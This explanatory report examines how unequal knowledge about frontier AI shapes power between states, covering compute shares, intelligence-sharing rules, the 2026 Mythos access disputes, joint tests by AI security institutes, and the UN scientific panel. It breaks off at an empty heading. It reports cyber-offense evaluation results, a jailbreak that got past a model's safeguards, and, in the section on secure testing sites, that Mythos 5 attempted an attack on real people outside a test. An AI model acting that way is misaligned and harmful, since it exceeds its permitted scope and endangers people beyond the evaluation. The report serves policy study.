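# International shared intelligence bodies for AI and the balance of power between states

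## What a shared intelligence body is and why unequal knowledge about AI matters

A shared intelligence body is an organisation that collects, pools or assesses information on behalf of several states. Governments have set up such bodies to learn things they all wanted to know but few could find out alone, such as whether a country is diverting uranium to weapons or whether a tremor was a nuclear test. Some are treaty organisations with their own inspectors and instruments, while others are small offices that read what national intelligence services choose to send them.

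Proposals for such a body for artificial intelligence (AI) start from the problem of unequal knowledge. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models (UN News, 2026), and those companies are the first to know what the models can do. The governments of these two dominant states are best placed to find out next. Middle powers, meaning states with substantial economic or diplomatic influence that host no leading AI developer or are far behind, mostly depend on others to tell them. A shared body could let them find out for themselves, but it could also become another channel for the dominant states to share information selectively, in their own interests.

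### From a question to a report

Intelligence is information gathered and assessed to support a government's decision. It can come from an intercepted call or from a company's annual accounts. Open-source intelligence draws on material that is public or for sale. The work has four steps. Suppose a health ministry fears that new AI models will help criminals break into hospital networks. First, officials turn that fear into a specific question, such as whether any model expected within six months could find and exploit flaws in the software that the country's hospitals run. Second, they collect information. Testers run existing models against copies of the software, researchers read the developers' published results, and an intelligence service might recruit an engineer who has seen an unreleased model. Third, analysts assess whether the engineer is reliable and how well results against a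 copy predict results on a live network. Fourth, they send a list of flaws to the hospitals' technicians and perhaps a one-page summary to the minister.

States can share at any of these steps, and each has a different drawback. They can divide the questions, so that one watches chip shipments, another tests models, and each relies on the other for the rest. They can collect jointly, which means letting foreigners into the station or the laboratory. They can hand over raw intelligence (an intercept, a satellite image, a test log) or only a finished assessment. *Improving U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Allies and Partners* (Byman, 2025) draws on more than 35 interviews with American and allied officials and experts. One former intelligence official stressed the value of raw material because it lets agencies "check each other's homework". A finished assessment is safer to give away because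 it hides where the information came from, but this also prevents the recipient from testing it.

Suppliers also try to control intelligence after they have shared it. Under a rule called originator control, a recipient may not pass intelligence on without the supplying state's consent. If the United States sends Germany a report on a Chinese data centre, Germany needs US consent before showing it to Brazil. In a shared body, the rule can leave staff with material that they may not show to half the members. The United States also uses a stricter marking, NOFORN, which bars release to any foreign national. Byman found that officers often apply it by default, even to information that reveals no very sensitive source, partly because they risk harsh penalties for sharing too much.

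Intelligence sharing works less well in larger groups. The intelligence scholar Jennifer Sims, whom Byman cites, holds that the least trusted member of a group generally sets the quality of what the others exchange. Large groups therefore tend to circulate broad reports without the useful detail. A body that included both the United States and China would face this problem acutely.

### Three kinds of body and five questions

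A *collecting body* gathers its own information. The organisation that watches for nuclear test explosions, for example, receives data from a worldwide network of seismic and other sensors built for the purpose. A *pooling body* relies only on what its members give it, as the European Union's intelligence centre largely does. An *assessing body* reviews published evidence and draws overall conclusions from it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the usual model, and the United Nations' new scientific panel on AI follows it in part.

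Real organisations mix the three. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, sends out inspectors and so collects. It also runs an Open Source Information System, which, as *Signals in the Noise* (2026) notes, draws on public signals to complement the inspectors' work. So the label settles less than one might hope, and five more practical questions do better at showing where the power in a given body lies:

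- Who collects the information? A body that cannot look for itself learns only what others decide to show it.
- Who sees the raw information? If only the supplier does, everyone else is taking the supplier's word.
- Who judges what it means? Independent staff, national delegates and the strongest member's own analysts may read the same evidence differently.
- Who can block action? A finding can die in a vote or a veto, or simply in a rule that a report needs every member's approval.
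- Who pays? A state that covers a large part of the budget can threaten to stop.

The members of a shared intelligence body often collect the information themselves, with their own satellites. Arms-control treaties use the term *national technical means* for a state's own satellites, sensors and signals collection, which it uses to check whether others are keeping an agreement. In their 1972 agreements on nuclear arms, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means. This suited two states that both had satellites, but it did little for other states. The idea has returned in proposals for AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives states' own information-gathering a part in checking compliance with a draft treaty that the United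 States and China would lead.

### Who has the machines, and who has the test results

Training and running a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, takes very large numbers of specialised chips. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the United States held 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI supercomputers in 2025, China held 15%, and all other countries together held 10%. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, uses public data to estimate where the world's AI chips have ended up since 2022. It puts the American share at 72% and the Chinese share at about 10%, including the chips China makes itself.

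The gap in computing power between the United States and China is growing. The United States accounted for 78% of the computing power added in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the same data, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but its share of computing power is much lower because many of those chips are weaker models. Of roughly 60 of the world's largest AI data centres that were running or under construction in July 2026, three were in China (Liang, 2026). Epoch AI estimates that one Chinese centre, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the largest American one.

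China is closer to the United States in AI models than in computing hardware. The United Nations panel counted 59 notable models from American institutions in 2025, 35 from Chinese institutions and 13 from the rest of the world. The Next Web (2026) gives lower counts of 50 American and 30 Chinese models, but the ratio is almost the same.

These figures describe countries, but governments own little of what the figures measure. Private firms produced 91% of the notable models of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of that year. The United Nations panel found that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the staff to assess a frontier model even if a developer gave them access. Knowledge is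 therefore unequal between companies and governments, and also between the governments that host the companies and those that do not. A body set up by states directly addresses the inequality between governments, but it can reduce the one between companies and governments only if some member can compel the companies to share information.

### How knowledge turns into power

Knowing about a threat early gives a state time to defend itself. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order under which developers may give the US government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) point out in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the scheme is voluntary and that the order does not specify what officials should test for. But the order puts the Treasury and two cybersecurity agencies in the lead, and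 it directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws. If a new model is good at breaking into computers, American agencies could start repairs up to a month before its release. A ministry in Nairobi or Madrid would start on release day, when criminals would also get access. Anthropic created a similar gap between defenders in April 2026, when it limited its Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could secure their software first.

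In a negotiation, the better-informed side knows what a concession is worth. If states were negotiating a cap on China's AI computing power, for example, the值 of the cap would depend on how much China already had. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought China between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025 (one H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single H100, a widely used Nvidia chip). The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total, which implies a total of roughly 2 million, of which about 1.3 million were not smuggled. Adding the low and high smuggling estimates to that 1.3 million gives a total between about 1.6 million and 2.9 million. A cap of 2.4 million could therefore let China increase its computing power by half or force it to give up about a sixth. The Chinese government presumably knows better than the US government which is closer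 to the truth. A middle power asked to endorse the deal would not know unless a better-informed party told it.

Accusations depend on evidence that other states can check, but those states often have no way to check it. A 2016 study that Byman cites found that the United States supplied 85% of South Korea's intelligence on North Korea from intercepted signals and satellite images. Some South Koreans claim that Washington knowingly passed on a false report that North Korea had sold nuclear material to Libya, when the seller was Pakistan, to keep Seoul fearful of its neighbour. Whether or not they are right about the motive, South Korea had little imagery or signals intelligence of its own to challenge such a report. Byman reports that worries about selective American sharing contributed to South Korea's decision to develop its own signals collection. Some Australian analysts draw a similar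 lesson from their country's decision to go to war in Iraq on incorrect American intelligence.

Public evidence shifts this balance a little. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. This is not proof, since trade statistics also differ for innocent reasons, but a government that doubts the argument can check both figures itself without relying on anyone's secret source.

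The effect on the agenda is harder to see because nobody has to win an argument. A former official of an American ally told Byman that US assessments had shaped that country's view of the world in dozens of small ways, until the two countries saw things more alike. Something comparable happened publicly in July 2026, when the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, infrastructure and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first. Participants in a later discussion, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, thought the UN panel's report had given the organisation a diagnosis that went beyond capacity-building into safety and security. That diagnosis might well have been different if the only detailed account available had come from Washington or Beijing.

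All of these routes depend on a state being able to act on what it learns. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that middle powers are building the capacity to observe advanced models, but that almost none of their evaluation bodies has the power to act on its findings. Outside the European Union, none of the jurisdictions studied legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. Better information would still help these states patch software and argue their case, but it would not by itself give them power over a company in California.

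### What a shared body could change, and the case against it

A shared body could reduce inequality in knowledge about AI. It could test models for members that have no laboratory, count chips and data centres, and give a small foreign ministry an assessment that no great power wrote. It could not hand out the money, chips and talent that produce a lead in AI. The Next Web reports that private AI investment in 2025 came to $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Talent is more evenly spread, since China produces far more top AI researchers than the United States, but TIME reports that many of them end up working in America.

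The division is not perfectly clean. Serious testing takes chips and skilled people, and some methods, such as checking a model's internal activity for signs of dishonesty, need access that only the developer can grant. Conversely, a state that knows how much it depends on foreign computing power can bargain harder for secure supplies. Equal access to a report would not produce equal knowledge, because a dominant state that joined would add its own secrets to what it read, but the report would raise the minimum that every member knows.

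The United States, which supplies most of the intelligence its allies use, has serious reasons not to go along. One is the safety of its sources. Each extra recipient raises the chance of a leak, and a report that reveals too much can get a human source killed or make a multibillion-dollar collection system worthless. Byman thinks the danger is greater now than in the years after 2001, because China and Russia have far more capable services than terrorist groups did and work hard to penetrate those of America's partners.

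Denying information to rivals also matters. An account of how investigators trace smuggled chips would help smugglers, and a detailed report on a model's weaknesses would help attackers. A state that is in an arms race, or believes it is, will not readily tell the other side how far ahead it is or where it is vulnerable.

Governments may also be slower to act on shared intelligence. A government with its own information can act the same day, alone or with partners it chooses, as the United States did in 2024 when it shared intelligence on Iranian ballistic missiles to help Israel withstand attacks in April and October. Members of a large body must first agree on what the information shows. *Signals in the Noise* finds a related problem in bodies anchored in the United Nations, where vetoes and scattered agendas have slowed agreement on new technologies.

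This case is strongest for raw intelligence from secret sources and weaker for material such as customs records and commercial satellite images, which expose no spy. Byman writes about what would serve American security, yet he concludes that Washington restricts too much. He recommends that it use NOFORN less often with allies outside its closest circle and share more on low-risk subjects to build trust. Those who defend secrecy as a way to deny information to rivals also tend to overlook its effect on allies. It leaves Tokyo and Berlin as uncertain as Beijing when they have to decide whether to follow Washington.

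### Where such bodies fit among proposals for AI institutions

*International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, sorts 49 proposals for new organisations into seven models: scientific consensus-building, political consensus-building and norm-setting, coordination of policy and regulation, enforcement of standards or restrictions, stabilisation and emergency response, international joint research, and distribution of benefits or access. None of the models is specific to intelligence, and the three kinds of shared intelligence body would fall under different ones. An assessing body belongs with scientific consensus-building, a collecting body with inspectors is closer to enforcement, and a pooling body that circulates warnings would fit best under emergency response.

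Many proposals that resemble a shared intelligence body aim to build scientific consensus. One, the Global AI Observatory, would keep a database of incidents and a registry of important AI systems, and publish an annual report. The Carnegie Council (2023), which promoted the idea, wanted it to work much faster than the IPCC and to stick to facts and analysis, leaving governments to decide what to do. Supporters of such proposals hope that agreement about facts will make it easier to agree on action. Pouget and Dennis (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, take climate change as their precedent and call a shared, science-based picture an important first step.

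The IPCC is a weaker precedent for an AI body than it looks. One critic cited in *International AI Institutions* observes that almost two decades of multilateral scientific assessment came before the IPCC, and that scientists agree much less about some AI risks than about the climate. Others point out that climate researchers have rich data and well-understood mechanisms, while those who study digital technologies often cannot get the data at all. A panel that reads only published work would lack the same data, which is the main reason to consider giving an AI body some means of collecting information, or at least a right to request what companies and governments hold.

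A single organisation is unlikely to do all this. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts a patchwork of overlapping institutions with different members, in which building a common scientific understanding is one of four functions. A patchwork lets a small group start without waiting for everyone. It also lets a state that dislikes one body's findings turn to another body or found a rival, which the paper considers especially common between adversaries such as the United States and China.

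## Who gets to test frontier models: the AI security institutes and Claude Mythos

A government that wants to know what a frontier model can do has to test it, and for the most capable models it needs the developer's permission. Several governments have set up AI security institutes (some call them AI safety institutes) to do this testing. The British institute, founded in 2023, tests leading models that developers volunteer before release. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos models strained this voluntary arrangement because both the company and the US government wanted to limit who could use them.

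### What other governments could learn about Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It limited access to participants in a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), the participants were 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and more than 40 organisations that Anthropic did not name. US government agencies also had the model. The UK's AI Security Institute was the only non-US government body on Chatham House's list.

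The AI Security Institute published its results the same month in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which covers two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag exercises, a model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at the expert level, where no model had completed a task before April 2025. The second kind is a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model must chain many steps together. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network and takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute thinks a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

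The institute's ranges had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in, but could not say how it would do against well-defended ones. The model failed a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. A month later, a newer version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). In November 2025, the institute had estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. It cut that estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend.

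Any government could read these findings, and they were good evidence that patching had become more urgent. But they did not identify flaws in the products that a particular ministry runs, whereas a Glasswing partner could use the model to look for flaws in its own code. The institute's advice to organisations was general: install security updates, control access, configure systems properly and keep logs.

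Governments without the model tried to negotiate access. In the European Parliament, the Czech member Markéta Gregorová wanted Europe to obtain Mythos "at any cost and as quickly as possible", according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives*. In mid-May, Anthropic reportedly agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system. Anthropic offered the EU access in early June, after weeks of talks. By then, OpenAI had decided to let the European Commission use GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's restricted cyber model.

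### Eighteen days in June, and a second dispute in September

Anthropic released the successor in two forms in early June. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that blocked high-risk work in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted and went only to a few trusted partners. On 12 June the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export control directive covering both. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the directive required a licence before any foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could have access.

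The letter did not explain the security concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company believed that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It argued that the technique had uncovered only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. The University of Surrey notes that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not separate foreign from American users at short notice.

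Because of the directive, the EU lost the access to Mythos that Anthropic had offered it only days before. SC Magazine UK reports that Legion, a legal AI software company, went to court on 23 June because its developers in Canada could no longer use the models. On 26 June the US government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a selected group of American companies and agencies. It lifted the directive on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that Anthropic was then still coordinating with the government over which foreign partners could have Mythos 5.

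Britain kept its testing access a little longer. Its testers had helped probe Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and by July they were testing Mythos 5. Then, on 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved Glasswing partners without first giving it to the UK institute. The Financial Times called this the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 that month, when it was no longer the newest version.

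Later in September it emerged that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold new models back from the UK institute until American officials had tested them. An official said this was "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The stated aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep its early access. When Bloomberg asked whether the deal would last, Narayan replied that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

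The UK institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks it has more overall capacity than its American counterpart. It still lost access to a model for reasons unrelated to its competence. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, concluded that governments should make independent testing mandatory. That would help if a company refused access, but much less if the US government blocked it. The University of Surrey recommends that states negotiate access guarantees with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts, which would at least involve the US government directly.

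### Executive Order 14409 and the Gold Eagle clearinghouse

The American rules for early testing come from the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Trump issued on 2 June, ten days before the export directive. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, runs a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. Officials use the benchmark to set a threshold, and the NSA's director decides which models exceed it and count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. The developer and the government then choose those partners together.

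The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If partners had a model for two months before general release, American agencies could have had it for three months. A foreign government outside the trusted group could therefore be more than 30 days behind the American agencies.

The order states that it authorises no mandatory licensing. Less than two weeks later, the Commerce Department nevertheless used export control law to impose a licence on Anthropic. The law firm Ropes & Gray worries in *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that companies could come to feel they must follow the voluntary scheme. It also calls putting an intelligence agency in charge of evaluating commercial AI a significant choice. The Commerce Department already had a voluntary testing programme, which OpenAI and Anthropic joined first and Google, Microsoft and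 xAI joined later, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026).

Officials are to share the assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", but the order does not mention allied governments. Washington could still brief them privately, but allies have no claim to the benchmark, the threshold or a model's score. The NSA also has its own use for the information. Chatham House cites reports that Anthropic engineers help the agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. The NSA has a large say in what others learn, and it has some reason to keep quiet about software flaws because it exploits them.

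The White House (2026) launched the order's clearinghouse in July under the name Gold Eagle. Participants report software flaws to the clearinghouse, which checks that the flaws are real, ranks the repairs and helps distribute patches. It also prevents several teams from scanning the same code. It works with American infrastructure companies and open-source projects.

Foreigners benefit from some of this. A repair to a widely used open-source program protects a hospital in Nairobi as soon as the hospital installs it. But Kenya's government does not see the list of unrepaired flaws and has no say over which are repaired first. Gold Eagle resembles a pooling body with one member state, and it faces some of the difficulties usual for such bodies. According to GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, its success depends on whether companies trust it enough to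 report what they find. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches GOLD EAGLE AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that at launch the government had not explained how it would protect the information.

### The European Union's answer

The European Commission presented its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* on 7 July, a week after the United States lifted the export directive. It complains that access to frontier models increasingly depends on "provider-specific and often non-European decisions". The Commission accepts that safety may justify restricting a model, but objects that outsiders often cannot tell what criteria the provider applied. According to The Record, the plan's most significant measure is a blueprint for "structured access" to advanced AI for cybersecurity. The Commission and ENISA are to draft the blueprint by the end of 2026.

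The plan has no legal force and urges member states to carry out existing cybersecurity laws. *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) found that the plan offered mostly recommendations while Brussels relied on negotiated access to American models. ENISA spent months in talks over Mythos even though EU law requires developers to have their models evaluated. Published criteria would still help, because a government that knew why it had been refused could try to meet the conditions.

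### The network of institutes and its three joint tests

The AI security institutes have an international network with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU's AI Office, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The network began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in late 2025. Its members compare and improve testing methods. Chatham House describes it as a loose network for sharing information about AI risks, not designed for political action.

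The network had published three joint testing exercises by October 2026. In the November 2024 pilot, the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). In the American part, which covered 14 languages, the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

The second exercise, in February 2025, covered safety in ten languages and also cybersecurity. For the language tests, Singapore gave more than 6,000 translated prompts to two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. Another AI model scored the answers and people checked the scores. The AI scorer and the people disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, including Japanese, where they disagreed on 18.9%.

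The third, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools, for fraud, cyberattacks and leaks of sensitive information. Automated scorers disagreed with people 15% to 41% of the time, depending on which model did the scoring. In most categories, disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so anyone testing a model in those languages needs people to check the automated scores.

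### Who ran the tests

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, used these exercises to examine who controls evaluation when several countries take part. Their framework has four dimensions:

- Power, which they divide in two. Design authority is the power to decide what to test and how to score it. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, money and model access that the test needs.
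- Access, meaning the terms on which an evaluator can use those resources, including how long they last and whether the evaluator runs the model itself.
- Adequacy, which covers both technical rigour and whether a test suits the place where people will use the model.
- Independence, or whether the evaluator can choose a target, publish the results and keep going without someone else's approval.

They first applied the framework to twelve African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. To find these projects, they searched academic databases, policy reports and code repositories, found more than 200 sources, and assessed 47 in detail. Three researchers coded each project separately from public documents and then settled their differences by discussion.

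Four projects were classified as "extractive collaboration", in which outsiders controlled the infrastructure and all or part of the design, while Africans supplied inputs such as data or annotation. In one, hospitals in five African countries contributed ultrasound scans to a study that researchers in Barcelona designed and analysed. The Barcelona team needed only one consumer-grade graphics card, so a shortage of chips cannot explain why the African hospitals did not run the analysis.

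Five more projects were "dependent innovation", meaning that African teams designed them but did not control the infrastructure needed to run or continue them. One was Uhura, a test of science knowledge and truthfulness in six African languages. Its designers used OpenAI's models through free credits that the company could withdraw. The remaining three were "constrained independence", where the team led the design and controlled at least some of the infrastructure. Only two of the twelve projects reached high independence, one by Sunbird AI in Uganda and one by South African universities. In both, the team controlled the design and the infrastructure. Sunbird's study used about 20 hours of high-end chip time, paid for by a foundation grant.

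Adan and colleagues then coded all ten members of the network to see whether the pattern came from scarcity in Africa or from the way countries organise joint tests. For each exercise, they recorded what each institute designed, whether it ran models, how it got access, how well the test worked in its language and what credit it received. This gave 29 records instead of 30 because the United States skipped the third exercise. Seven records have no information on roles because the pilot's report names only its three leaders. The table shows each institute's documented role. "Helped" means that the institute had a role such as translation, advice or task design, and that there is no record of it running models.

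| Institute | Pilot, November 2024 | Second exercise, February 2025 | Third exercise, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Not documented | Ran models | Ran models |
| Canada | Not documented | Helped | Helped |
| EU AI Office | Not documented | Helped | Ran models |
| France | Not documented | Helped | Ran models |
| Japan | Not documented | Led and ran models | Helped |
| Kenya | Not documented | Helped | Helped |
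| Singapore | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| South Korea | Not documented | Helped | Ran models |
| United Kingdom | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| United States | Led and ran models | Helped | Absent |

The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya's part grew. In the second exercise, its staff annotated and analysed answers in Kiswahili. In the third, they designed ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, along with the tools for them, and helped analyse the records of the cybersecurity tests. Singapore then ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own rules. The Australian, French and South Korean institutes also designed new parts of the third exercise without leading it, and all three ran models. The study found no documented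 case of Kenya running models.

Money alone does not explain the division, since Canada did not run models in any documented exercise either. The study also cannot show that anyone kept Kenya or Canada from running them. It relies on published documents, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's and may omit roles that existed. Canada may have been content to specialise in translation and analysis. Adan and colleagues plan interviews to find out.

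The result also follows partly from the framework's definition of independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat a test, so evaluators without infrastructure will tend to score low. The more informative result is that no African project rose above partial independence through control over design alone. But twelve projects are too few for statistics, and two of them are Kenya's roles in the joint exercises, so the two halves of the study overlap.

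### A shared intelligence body or a club of unequal testers

The network's leaders shared some of the raw test material with other members. Kenyan analysts read test records, and Kenyan staff co-authored the reports on the second and third exercises. A government that learns how to build a fraud test can use that knowledge later without asking anyone.

In its published exercises, the network has not pooled information about models that its members could not otherwise obtain. Llama 3.1, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 are open-weight models, which anyone with enough computing power can download and run. The third exercise ended nine months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the network had published no other by October 2026. Anthropic shared detailed knowledge about Mythos with selected governments and firms, while the network's other members could read the UK institute's public report.

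Members can also share information in pairs. In May 2026 the British and Australian institutes agreed to exchange research findings and collaborate on evaluation practice. Such agreements are easier to reach than a rule for ten members, but they help the institutes that already have something to trade. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but Adan and colleagues found no public record that it has dedicated computing power.

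On this evidence, the network is a group of unequal testers that share methods. It narrows the skills gap among its members and could become a shared intelligence body if they agreed to pool results on restricted models. They would still need access to those models, and the United States hosts most of the relevant developers. It co-led the pilot joint test, advised on cybersecurity in the second and did not take part in the third. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. A government with that view could see a group of foreign institutes that depends on early access to American models as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Chatham House, by contrast, wants middle powers to strengthen the network for use in a crisis.

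### The risks of pooling test results

Circulating test results on a restricted model widely carries risks. A full test log may contain a working attack on a software flaw that nobody has fixed yet, or a prompt that defeats the model's safeguards. It may also reveal trade secrets, such as how a developer gets a model to use tools well. To limit such risks, Executive Order 14409 makes early government access subject to rules on confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property.

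Results also show rivals what is achievable, such as a model taking over a 32-step network. The UK institute added that performance was still rising at its limit of 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) per attempt, which suggests that using more tokens would improve it further. But Anthropic had advertised the model's abilities itself, and the institute published its scores, so both evidently thought this risk acceptable. The objection is much stronger for unrepaired flaws and working jailbreaks, where one leak could do serious harm. It hardly applies to joint tests of open-weight models, which outsiders can repeat.

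One answer is tiered access, in which a few trusted institutes would see the full logs, a larger group would get scores and warnings, and everyone else would read a public report. A similar arrangement already exists, with American agencies at the top and most of the world at the bottom, but there are no agreed rules for how a country moves up. G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme in June, and Chatham House expects the discussion to increase fears of a gap between countries with access and those without. If the US government assigned the tiers, it would also keep most of its advantage. A joint committee working from published criteria might be fairer, though it would have to refuse some of its members' allies.

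Summaries are safer and cheaper, and a small ministry may prefer one to a thousand pages of logs, but it must then trust whoever wrote the summary. In the third joint exercise, automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers in at least 15% of cases. A country that saw only the final score for Kiswahili could not have noticed the disagreement. Technicians also cannot repair flaws that a summary leaves out.

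Secure testing sites would let visitors do their own checking. Kenyan staff could bring their fraud tasks to a guarded laboratory in London or Singapore, run them on a restricted model and leave with approved results, while the model and the full logs stayed behind. This would meet one of the conditions Adan and colleagues propose, that every participant should have direct access to the model. The sites would be expensive, and their safeguards can fail. In July 2026, during one of the UK institute's evaluations, Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people outside the test.

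The host or the developer could also shut a visitor out at any time. That power is a sensible protection against leaks, but it also keeps the weaker testers dependent. Adan and colleagues want written access terms that last several years, and an agreement could limit withdrawal of access to cases such as a proven security breach. Such an agreement would have helped in June 2026 only if it had bound the US government as well as Anthropic.

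## The UN scientific panel and the International AI Safety Report

Governments that cannot test a restricted model have to rely on what others publish about it. Two international groups of scientists assess and summarise this evidence for governments but run no tests of their own. They are the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the team behind the *International AI Safety Report*, which Britain launched in 2023.

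### How the UN panel works

In September 2024, UN member states agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create the panel, then spent almost a year negotiating how it would work. The UN General Assembly adopted the terms without a vote on 26 August 2025, in a resolution titled *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They analyse existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. They publish one summary report a year, plus shorter briefs on particular topics, and these must be useful to policymakers without telling them what to do. The resolution limits the panel to non-military matters, so it cannot assess some of the uses of AI that most directly affect the balance of power.

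The Secretary-General held an open call that drew more than 2,600 candidates (Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*). The UN's telecommunications agency, its digital office and UNESCO reviewed them (Citizen Portal's *UN announces independent international scientific panel on AI approved by General Assembly*). The Secretary-General then proposed a list of 40, which the Assembly had to approve. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. The United States, China and Germany have two members each, and 34 other countries have one. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

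During the negotiations, governments argued about how much influence they should have over the panel. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries at the UN, recalls in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the bloc wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The two sides agreed more easily that the panel should be independent of large technology companies. They could not agree on detailed working rules, so the panel has to write its own.

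### The vote of February 2026 and the American objection

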